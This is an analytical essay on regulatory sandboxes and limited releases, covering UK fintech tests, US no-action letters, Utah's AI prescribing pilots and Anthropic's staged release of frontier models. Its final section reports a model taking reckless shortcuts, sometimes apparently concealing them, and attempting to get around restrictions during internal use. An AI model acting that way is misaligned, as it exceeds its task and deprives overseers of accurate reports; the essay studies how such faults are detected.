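The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five conditions that an applicant must meet. Its business must provide or support financial services in the UK. Its product must be genuinely new and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must need the sandbox and be ready to test.

Most start-ups then need a *restricted authorisation*, which covers only the activities in the test, up to the volume in their testing plan. Banks and other firms that already have full authorisation can also take part.

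The sandbox does not exempt firms from the law. The FCA can waive some of its own rules, explain how it would interpret others, or promise not to discipline a firm over the test. Such a promise does not change the firm's liability to its customers, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page.

A case officer helps each firm design its test, which in the early years had to fit within six months. Every firm must submit a final report and have a plan to close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA also adds safeguards for particular products. For example, it required many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies to guarantee full refunds if the money was lost. Another firm promised home sellers an interest-free loan for 95% of the property's value if it couldn't find a buyer within 90 days, and the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover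 those promises.

The usual safeguard in tests of automated financial advice was a qualified adviser who checked the software's recommendations. In one test, customers received the software's report immediately but were not supposed to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. Unlike a robotaxi's safety driver, the adviser steps in only after the software has finished. The share of reports that advisers corrected would therefore directly measure the software's error rate, but the FCA's 2017 report did not include it.

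### What the figures count

The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts of firms and accepted 50. Of those, 41 had begun or finished testing by October 2017. The other nine could not test, some because they failed to secure a partner they needed.

Of the 24 firms accepted into the first cohort, 75% (about 18) completed their tests. Around 90% of those (about 16) were heading for a wider launch, which is only two-thirds of the firms accepted.

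The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a response to a freedom of information request, provides later totals. It lists 55 acceptances in the first two cohorts instead of 50.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two cohorts | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| All seven cohorts, 2016–2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
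| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |
| July 2016 to March 2026, except January to March 2024 | 823 | 202 | 25% |

The latest acceptance rate may rise, because some applications may still have been awaiting a decision. There were fewer tests than acceptances. According to the FCA's ten-year review, only 44% of accepted firms that serve financial institutions rather than the public went on to test their product.

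None of these figures measures safety. A firm may launch because customers like a product that will hurt them later, or abandon a harmless product because nobody wants it. The one firm that used its exit plan in the first year did so because it had too few customers.

The FCA's indicators of success for consumer protection were that all the tests had followed its standard safeguards and that it had worked with firms on additional ones. These indicators don't show how well the safeguards worked. The 2017 report gives no totals for customers who took part, complained, received refunds or lost money. Even if a test had 300 customers and none lost money, the true rate of loss could still be 1%. At that rate, 1,000 people would lose money after a launch to 100,000 customers.

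Six months is also too short to reveal many financial harms. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms* list includes credit from Zilch, which customers repay over six weeks, so a six-month test can follow about four rounds of repayment. But the list also includes automated advice for people approaching retirement, who may not discover for ten years that the advice was poor.

Borrowers who repay reliably while jobs are plentiful may default together in a recession. A test with 300 borrowers in a growing economy therefore provides little evidence about how the same loans would perform in a downturn, even if every borrower repays on time.

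Some of the products that could do the most harm never entered the sandbox. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the FCA's initial requirements, so some sold policies backed by an established insurer instead. That backing protected customers, but it meant the tests provided little evidence about whether a new insurer could pay its claims.

### Evidence on funding, survival and speed

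*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is the best outcome study. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The researchers followed 56 sandbox firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The firms entered in five cohorts, so the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those yet to enter.

In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. When the researchers compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar fintech firms that never entered the sandbox, they again found an increase in capital of about 15%.

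By early 2022, 75% of sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of similar firms outside the sandbox. Because the samples were so small, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points.

The increase in funding after entry is hard to interpret because the FCA chooses which firms to admit. It looks for products that are new, useful and ready to test, and a firm with such a product might have attracted investors anyway. A firm might also delay raising money until it knows whether the FCA has accepted it, which would make the increase look larger.

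Comparing early entrants with later ones removes much of this bias, because the FCA selected both. The researchers found few differences between cohorts in age, location or revenue. The survival result is weaker because it relies on a comparison with firms outside the sandbox. The researchers matched those firms on age, location, industry, business status and the chief executive's gender, but could not match them on product quality. A comparison with applicants that the FCA narrowly rejected would be more convincing, but the FCA does not publish their names.

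The FCA's own evaluation, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), reports that start-ups in the first cohort had received £135 million in equity funding and that about 80% of firms that tested successfully were still operating, a figure that excludes firms that never completed a test. Firms that received help from any of the FCA's innovation services also obtained authorisation about 40% faster than its standard times. The help may not explain the whole difference, because these firms may have been better prepared than other applicants.

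A firm's funding and survival are poor measures of consumer harm. A lender can attract investors and stay in business for years while charging customers more than they realize, and a firm can close without its customers losing money. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers.

### What happened after full authorisation

In the first year, most firms that completed their tests under a restricted authorisation then obtained full authorisation, which let them sell to many more people. Evaluators of the sandbox should therefore check how many of these firms later lost their permission, faced enforcement or became insolvent.

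The FCA's public records make it difficult to tell whether sandbox firms harmed consumers. Its list of accepted firms describes each product but not what later happened to the firm, so readers have to look up each one on the official register. The FCA's *Innovation Hub* (2023) data page covers the firms' sectors, technologies and locations, but not what happened to their customers.

The survival data from Cornelli and colleagues provide partial evidence about consumer harm. A quarter of the sandbox firms had failed by early 2022, but the researchers counted any dissolved, dormant or liquidated firm as a failure. The figure therefore includes orderly closures in which customers may not have lost money, as well as insolvencies in which they may have. It also omits any firm that stayed in business after the FCA disciplined it.

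Some closures probably had more to do with the industry than with the sandbox. In the first two cohorts, 17 firms used distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The FCA's report on 2025, *Innovation Insights*, notes relatively high closure rates among cryptocurrency and blockchain firms in Britain and abroad.

The FCA's ten-year review describes what later happened to selected firms. Several were still growing, and another company had bought Nivaura, which automated the issuing of bonds. Because the FCA chose these examples, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and a sale can follow either success or financial trouble.

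Researchers could produce a proper count by looking up every accepted firm in the FCA's register and in company records. They would need to sort cancelled permissions by reason, because a firm may give up its permission because it has stopped trading. To judge whether the sandbox made any difference, they would also need to know what happened to rejected applicants, so the FCA would have to share those firms' names. In 2019 the FCA said it would track firms for longer and collect more information so it could compare them with similar firms it had not helped.

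### Why Upstart's special treatment ended early

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, has issued *no-action letters*, in which it promises not to take action against a company under specified laws. It sent the first in September 2017 to Upstart, whose AI model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The model uses information that traditional lenders often ignore, including an applicant's education.

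The bureau issued a second letter, valid for three years, in November 2020. In it, the bureau promised not to act against Upstart's model under the law against discrimination in lending or under its own powers over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). In return, Upstart had to report regularly on the model's performance and notify the bureau before making significant changes.

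Early results looked good. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower, according to the Chicago Fed's *Recent fair lending developments*. The test was also large. Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, while the second letter was in force.

In April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add many new variables to the model. The bureau wanted more time to review them. Upstart said it needed to respond quickly to market changes and asked the bureau to end the letter early, which the bureau did on 8 June.

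Upstart's stated reason for giving up its protection was that it wanted to change the model without waiting for a review. The CFPB announced no finding that borrowers had been harmed, but it had not found the model lawful either. Almost five years after the first letter, the bureau said it had "not performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether the model broke the discrimination law. It also said that keeping the letter in force responsibly would require more rigorous monitoring.

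The more detailed public evidence came from an independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. Upstart had appointed it in an agreement with two advocacy groups worried about the use of educational data. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) covers the monitor's tests on an earlier version of the model. The monitor found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close substitutes for race, but it did find that the model approved Black applicants less often, by a margin large enough to matter in practice.

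A lender with such a gap has not necessarily broken the law, but another model might meet its needs with a smaller gap, and the monitor believed it had found one. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but would not accept its test for choosing between models. Under that test, an alternative would qualify if its accuracy fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart argued that this would reduce accuracy too much.

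The two sets of results are compatible because a model can approve more people than an older one and still approve Black applicants less often than others. Under the first letter, Upstart compared its model with a traditional one, whereas the monitor also looked for a less discriminatory alternative. A regulator that only compares a new product with the old one can miss avoidable harm.

### Protection, learning and the appearance of approval

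The strongest argument for sandboxes is that their safeguards prevent serious harm from the start. If a test has 200 customers who can each lose at most £500, the total loss cannot exceed £100,000, and the firm can set that money aside in advance. A robotaxi company can't reverse a fatal crash by setting money aside. Some financial harms are also hard to repair. For example, someone who follows bad debt advice may lose their home before any compensation arrives.

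The same safeguards limit what a test can prove. A refund guarantee protected customers who transferred money during the test, so we learn little about their risk if the firm drops the guarantee after launch. The FCA could ask firms to record every loss that a safeguard prevented. A firm that refunded ten lost transfers would then have evidence of danger, even though no customer ended up worse off.

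Regulators also learn from sandboxes. Tests of digital currency transfers showed the FCA that volatile prices, uncertain transaction times and a shortage of exchanges could cause problems. The FCA also saw banks refuse accounts to firms in the sandbox, which it might not have discovered by reading applications. More recently, it used a test by Count Finance to explore the risks of fully automated financial advice.

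Unrelated tests are hard to compare. The FCA now plans to test more firms in groups, beginning with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. If those firms all report the same measures, the FCA can see which safeguards work best. The FCA has shown that sandbox tests can produce good comparative evidence of benefits. In one early test of a savings product, customers saved significantly more than a control group. Firms could often use control groups to look for harm too, for example by comparing missed payments or overdraft charges.

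Critics worry that admission to a sandbox looks like official approval, and Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it may act as a "stamp of approval" for investors. Funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after entry, before most firms could have finished a six-month test, so investors were responding at least partly to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, or to the help it would receive, rather than to test results.

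Disclaimers may not stop people from reading a regulator's approval as an endorsement. The bureau stated in its letter to Upstart that the letter was not an endorsement, yet outside observers seem to have read it as one, according to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025). Upstart went public within weeks of the second letter. The bureau also gave special approval to Payactiv, which offers wage advances, and later found evidence that the company was using the approval in its marketing to suggest an endorsement. After the bureau warned that it might end the approval, Payactiv asked it to do so. Again, the stated reason for ending it was not harm to customers.

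In January 2025 the bureau adopted stricter terms for no-action letters. Companies could not advertise a letter, and it would lapse if the product changed materially without the bureau's agreement. The second rule addressed the problem with Upstart's model. The bureau withdrew the policy that May, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

Publishing results would probably correct a false impression better than a disclaimer. If the FCA added each firm's number of customers, complaints and refunds to its list of accepted firms, investors and customers could tell which firms had completed a large test without harming anyone and which had only been admitted.

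## State pilots of AI in medicine and law

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox for AI that does work normally reserved for licensed professionals. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set a state rule aside for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the field agrees. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and the state can end it at any time, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office mainly wants to find out whether the rule should change.

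Britain's financial regulator published little about what happened to customers in its fintech sandbox. Utah publishes each agreement, including the figures the company must report every month, and has released some early results from its first prescribing pilot.

### Renewing existing prescriptions

In that pilot, an AI system from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

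The AI confirms the existing prescription and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment still works. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician if the answers conflict or the case is complicated. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians check renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, they check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the original sizes as 250 patients for the first phase and 1,000 for the second.

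If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% by the rule of three. But with 192 drugs, that averages little more than one renewal per drug. If the drugs fell into ten equally common groups, each group would have only 25 renewals, and its error rate could be as high as 11%.

The state has since fixed much of this problem. Each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can leave the first phase, and the office must approve the move. A group could still qualify mainly on renewals of its most common drug, so the office should also check the number of renewals for each of the riskier drugs.

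For a separate pilot of psychiatric refills, the Utah Department of Commerce sets explicit targets for how often physicians agree with the AI. The rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Whether nine is acceptable depends on how serious they are, because the rate counts a needlessly short refill the same as a dangerous one.

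#### Early results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

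The update doesn't give the number of renewals, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious incidents. A physician also still had to approve every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents reflects the AI and the physicians together, as with a robotaxi and its safety driver. The disagreements between the AI and the physicians are better evidence about the AI alone, because it makes its recommendation before the physician decides.

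The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the state medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is more informative than Doctronic's figure of 99% agreement with physicians' treatment plans (Deseret News, 2026), because it accounts for cases where competent doctors disagree. The slides also describe the AI as generally overcautious. The state considers that good, but a patient whose renewal is delayed may run out of medicine. Doctronic's agreement sensibly requires separate agreement rates for the requests the AI accepts and those it denies.

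### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Adults pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face. The AI chooses from a fixed set of creams and other topical treatments. Under rules that Nolla calls hard stops, it cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is severe.

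ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily. This stage covers 500 patients.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The second stage ends at the 500th patient if the 500 include the first 100. But KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the stage covers roughly the next 500, which would put the end near the 600th. According to the state's FAQ, two independent physicians approve each prescription at the start, and later checks are weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third.

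The table shows what a record with no errors would prove, if the reviewers catch every error and one patient's result doesn't affect another's.

| Patients without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of including an error that affects 1 patient in 100 | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% | 5% |

A clean record over 500 cases would be good evidence against common mistakes, but it would provide little evidence about a severe reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. Mild skin creams were a sensible place for the state to start because such reactions matter less for them than for most drugs.

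To advance from the first stage, according to the FAQ, Nolla needs physicians to agree with at least 95% of its AI's decisions, and the AI must not have missed a hard stop. An AI that physicians would disagree with on one patient in ten has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients, so this stage can catch a poor system. It may also delay an acceptable one. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but a system with a true agreement rate of 96% would still have about a one-in-five chance of falling below 95% over 100 patients.

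The rule about hard stops is harder to interpret because the result depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the AI caught all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of such cases. Nolla could test this much faster by running several hundred invented patients with known exclusions through the system.

Sampling in the third stage can also miss rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 prescriptions, ten of which are dangerous, and physicians review a random 10%. They have a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. The same physicians would use their time better if they reviewed every prescription for the patients most likely to be harmed and a smaller share of the rest.

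### Errors that a prescription review would miss

A physician who reviews the AI's decision usually has to rely on the information the AI collected. If the AI never asked about a relevant condition, the reviewer may not know about it either. Suppose 2% of patients have a new illness that makes their drug unsafe, and neither the AI nor the physician knows. The AI and the physician could agree on every case even though 2% of the prescriptions were wrong.

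The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines this problem. Doctronic could check a national record of drugs dispensed by pharmacies, but it did not have to obtain a patient's full medical record. A dispensing record may not show that a patient has become pregnant, that their kidneys are failing, or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week. Someone who takes an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription, which could make the drug a poor choice.

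The office could measure how often this happens by obtaining full records for a random sample of consenting patients and asking physicians to review the decisions again. If 300 reviews found no dangerous omission, the upper bound on the rate would be 1%. Patients who consent may differ from those who refuse, but the result would still be far more useful than another 300 agreements based on the same incomplete information.

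Physician review before treatment also can't catch harm that appears later, such as a bad reaction to a cream after three weeks. Nolla asks patients to check in every week, which should reveal many of these reactions. But the stages are based on the number of patients, and 100 people could enrol in a few days. The AI could then start prescribing alone before anyone had used a cream for a month. The TGN1412 drug trial made the same mistake by dosing volunteers minutes apart, too soon to see how the first would react. A minimum follow-up period for the first 100 patients would give delayed reactions time to appear before the AI prescribes alone.

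Patients will not report some reactions to Nolla. A patient whose face swells may go to the nearest clinic and cancel the subscription, so Nolla should contact patients who stop responding instead of leaving them out of its results.

Ordinary use also reveals little about how the system responds to people who try to deceive it. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's AI found potential vulnerabilities that a few hundred honest patients would probably never have exposed. The state concluded, reasonably it seems, that typical users were unlikely to be harmed and that hard stops would prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances.

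A physician reviewing an AI's recommendations may read less carefully after approving 80 sensible ones in a row, and miss an error. The state could ask some reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer, or add a few deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch.

### The medical board's objections

Physicians' groups warned in January that the renewal pilot put patients at risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it immediately. They worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and that financial motives might override patient safety.

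*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted. The board only advises the state's licensing division, so it could not stop the pilot itself. The state refused the day after the board asked. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician still approved every refill, that they received monthly reports, and that they could change or cancel the pilot. They also denied having any interest in Doctronic's financial success.

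The state's reply gave a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it did not justify starting the second, in which a physician no longer gives approval in advance.

In its May memo, the state responded more fully to the criticism about medical records. It noted that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on dispensing records, and that busy clinics often approve renewals without much review. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement for records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask anyone who declines both to explain why.

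This is a fair argument about access, but the case for safety is weaker. Even by the memo's account, a patient's history matters most in managing chronic disease. The case for safety also relies partly on physicians' approval in the first phase, but that protection is temporary and doesn't supply the missing records. The poor quality of some ordinary renewals doesn't show that the AI's renewals are equally safe. The state could find out by randomly assigning requests to the AI or to a physician and comparing hospital visits and missed doses.

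Some of the board members' specific concerns led to changes. Aaron and Robertson (2026) note in *The First AI Drug Prescriber* that Doctronic's list included corticosteroids and drugs that prevent blood clots. The state had said the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but its memo proposed requiring recent test results for three anti-clotting drugs and a diuretic. The memo also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. Experts found these problems by reading the drug list, before the pilot had hurt anyone.

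The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals. This first pilot clearly improved the rules for a later one. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm that its AI causes under the pilot.

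The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office, and the state's slides mention about 40 new ones. Nolla must report a severe reaction or critical system failure within 24 hours, and any such event immediately returns the system to full physician review. This is better than waiting for officials to decide on a suspension, provided the company learns of the event.

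State pilots still raise questions under federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO's article whether Nolla's AI is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. Utah responds to such concerns by saying that its agreements change only state rules and do not interfere with the FDA. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Gerke's question. The answer matters because AI medical devices that companies launched without clinical studies have tended to have more recalls.

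### Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah's older sandbox covers legal services and is not limited to AI. The Utah Supreme Court opened it in August 2020 under its Standing Order No. 15. It allows non-lawyers to own law firms, and people or software without a law licence to provide some legal help.

Participating companies report the services they deliver and the complaints they receive. The court's regulators look for three kinds of harm: the customer gets a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fails to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary legal service. The regulators can then compare the number of complaints about these harms with the number of services delivered.

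This definition of harm is better than a count of unhappy customers, but the ratio can still mislead. Someone who never learns that they had a good defence against eviction won't complain about the advice they received. If a company had five complaints of harm in 50,000 services, the reported rate would be one in 10,000, but if only one harmed customer in 50 complained, the real rate would be one in 200. A company that answers thousands of short questions will also have a lower rate than one that handles whole divorces, even if its advice is no better. Independent lawyers could avoid both problems by reviewing a random sample of completed cases.

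The court planned a two-year experiment and later extended it to seven years. It also tightened its entry rules, so companies must show how they will reach people the legal market serves poorly. That requirement concerns access more than safety, so a company could fail to meet it without harming anyone.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for breaches during the test, but it is still liable for any damage it causes.

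Companies can also test certain high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, on real people outside a sandbox. An authority must first approve the plan, though in many cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent. A test can last six months, with one possible six-month extension. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, which works well for loan applications that someone can reconsider but would be much harder once a patient has taken a drug.

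A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies more time to test their systems before they must comply. It also weakens their reason to test in a sandbox, because protection from fines matters little until the duties apply.

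## What limited releases of frontier AI models have shown

A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. In a *staged release*, its developer gives access to a small group first, then to larger ones. The developer usually decides for itself when to widen access, whereas Utah's officials decide when a company's AI may prescribe without a physician's approval. The developer also designs many of the tests and chooses which results to publish.

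Limited releases have exposed serious faults that earlier tests missed. But if the developer measures the wrong thing, a limited release can also miss a fault that becomes obvious within days of a full launch.

### The steps before general release

A developer may give a model first to its own staff, then to outside testers, then to chosen customers and finally to the public. These steps often overlap. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, took all of them in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed it.

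| Step | Who uses the model | What the developer can learn | Mythos models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | How it behaves in long, real tasks | From 24 February |
| Outside testing | Specialists, government bodies | Dangerous abilities, resistance to attack | Before 7 April |
| Preview | Chosen organisations | Usefulness and faults in particular jobs | About 50 organisations from 7 April, about 150 more from June |
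| General release | The public | Faults and misuse across all kinds of use | From 9 June, with extra safeguards |

Internal use of AI agents counts as real operation because employees let the agents edit code and run commands on company systems. An agent can destroy work or leak information there before any customer can use it.

Outside testers mostly measure what a model can do. One group found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak defences, and the result doesn't show how often the model would cause harm in ordinary work.

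Developers don't release every model they use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company will use only internally. The most capable model in use may therefore not be one the public can buy.

A developer can also limit what people do with a model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations. A developer can also loosen these limits in steps. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed some searching for software flaws but kept most of the earlier restrictions.

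### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2, a model that writes text, was an early example of a staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce convincing false text. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites GPT-2 as a precedent for today's intermediate forms of release.

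Delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model gave OpenAI time to look for misuse of the smaller versions and study how well people and software could recognise machine-written text. When it published the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi considers the original worry reasonable, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

The method had two weaknesses. A smaller model writes less convincingly, so its record was weak evidence about the full model. People could also download each version and run it on their own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor or withdraw it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can do both.

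### What internal use of Mythos revealed

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to delay its own staff's use of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a 24-hour review in which only a small group had access. Researchers ran about a dozen kinds of checks. In one, they replayed a week of real requests employees had made to coding agents and monitored what the new model did. The researchers found no evidence that it was pursuing coherent goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

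The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when Anthropic monitored wider internal use. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The model generally took reckless shortcuts to complete an assigned task, and in rare cases it seemed to conceal them. Anthropic changed the training and did not see the same kinds of severe misbehaviour in the final version, though the model still took shortcuts when less was at stake.

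Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed this. Its automated tester did not imitate very long working sessions well, and many of the worst behaviours were rare. A small group of testers could not produce the variety of situations that the whole staff did. The 24-hour limit also encouraged reviewers to look for blatant failures.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. Its main automated audit had 2,300 sessions. At that rate, a random sample of 2,300 responses would have at most about a 21% chance of including such an attempt. The audit sessions were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they should have had a better chance than a random sample, but only if they resembled the long sessions in which the problem arose.

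Outside partners in a small Anthropic pilot reported no serious incidents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic did not publish how much the partners used the model, and partners can report only what they notice. Inside the company, Anthropic used software to search records of the model's work for signs of trouble. A developer that relies on customers' reports during a preview could easily miss the mistakes of a model that conceals them.

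Incidents in real use can also provide better tests. After later incidents involving Mythos 5, Anthropic recreated one scenario in simulation and tested two newer models on it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but at rates the company found concerning.

### A preview for defenders

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally because the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. In *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of 7 April 2026, the company instead offered the model to large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms allowed them to use it only for security work.

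The preview was meant mainly to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical model of this race, in which better AI speeds up both sides. In each round, the defender tries to find a flaw, write a fix, test it or release it. After the release, the defender has to wait for users to install the fix. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the published fix.

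In their calculations, giving both sides the same improved AI did not help the defender and could leave it worse off. Giving it to the defender first reduced the harm. This result depends on attackers staying a generation behind during the preview, so another developer could end the head start by releasing an equally capable model. The researchers took their estimates of AI abilities from a panel of language models, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general argument.

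Testing whether safeguards could make the model safe for the public was a separate task. Anthropic planned to introduce new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and improve them there. This was sensible because vetted partners had little reason to attack the safeguards. The Opus release could show how often the safeguards failed, but not how much damage a stronger model would do when they failed.

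The terms also kept the partners away from most ordinary uses. A bank looking for flaws in its software would learn little about how the model treats a lonely teenager or answers a medical question. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse. That advice protected the partners, but the preview provided less evidence about those situations as a result.

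#### What Anthropic published

Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. This suggests a large improvement but doesn't measure it precisely, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

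Anthropic reported that its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects found 6,202 possible flaws that the model rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. If the rest are similar, the search found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Fixing the software flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

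*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking outsiders to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But an independent reviewer could check the full records in confidence and publish the totals, as the security firms did for part of the open-source search.

Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings of all severities, or 0.8%. Most of those findings had not yet reached a maintainer, so the low figure partly reflects a review backlog. About 9% of the findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates had been fixed. Giving defenders early access does not help much until they can act on what they find.

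These figures measure the preview's benefits better than its risks. The May update gives no count of the model's reckless actions at partner organisations or of attempts to misuse it, and no measure of how much work the model did for those organisations. Other developers could learn how many software flaws to expect from the update, but not how often the model caused problems.

#### The move to general release

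In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, but that it hoped to release one after developing those safeguards. On 2 June it extended the preview to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological topics, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

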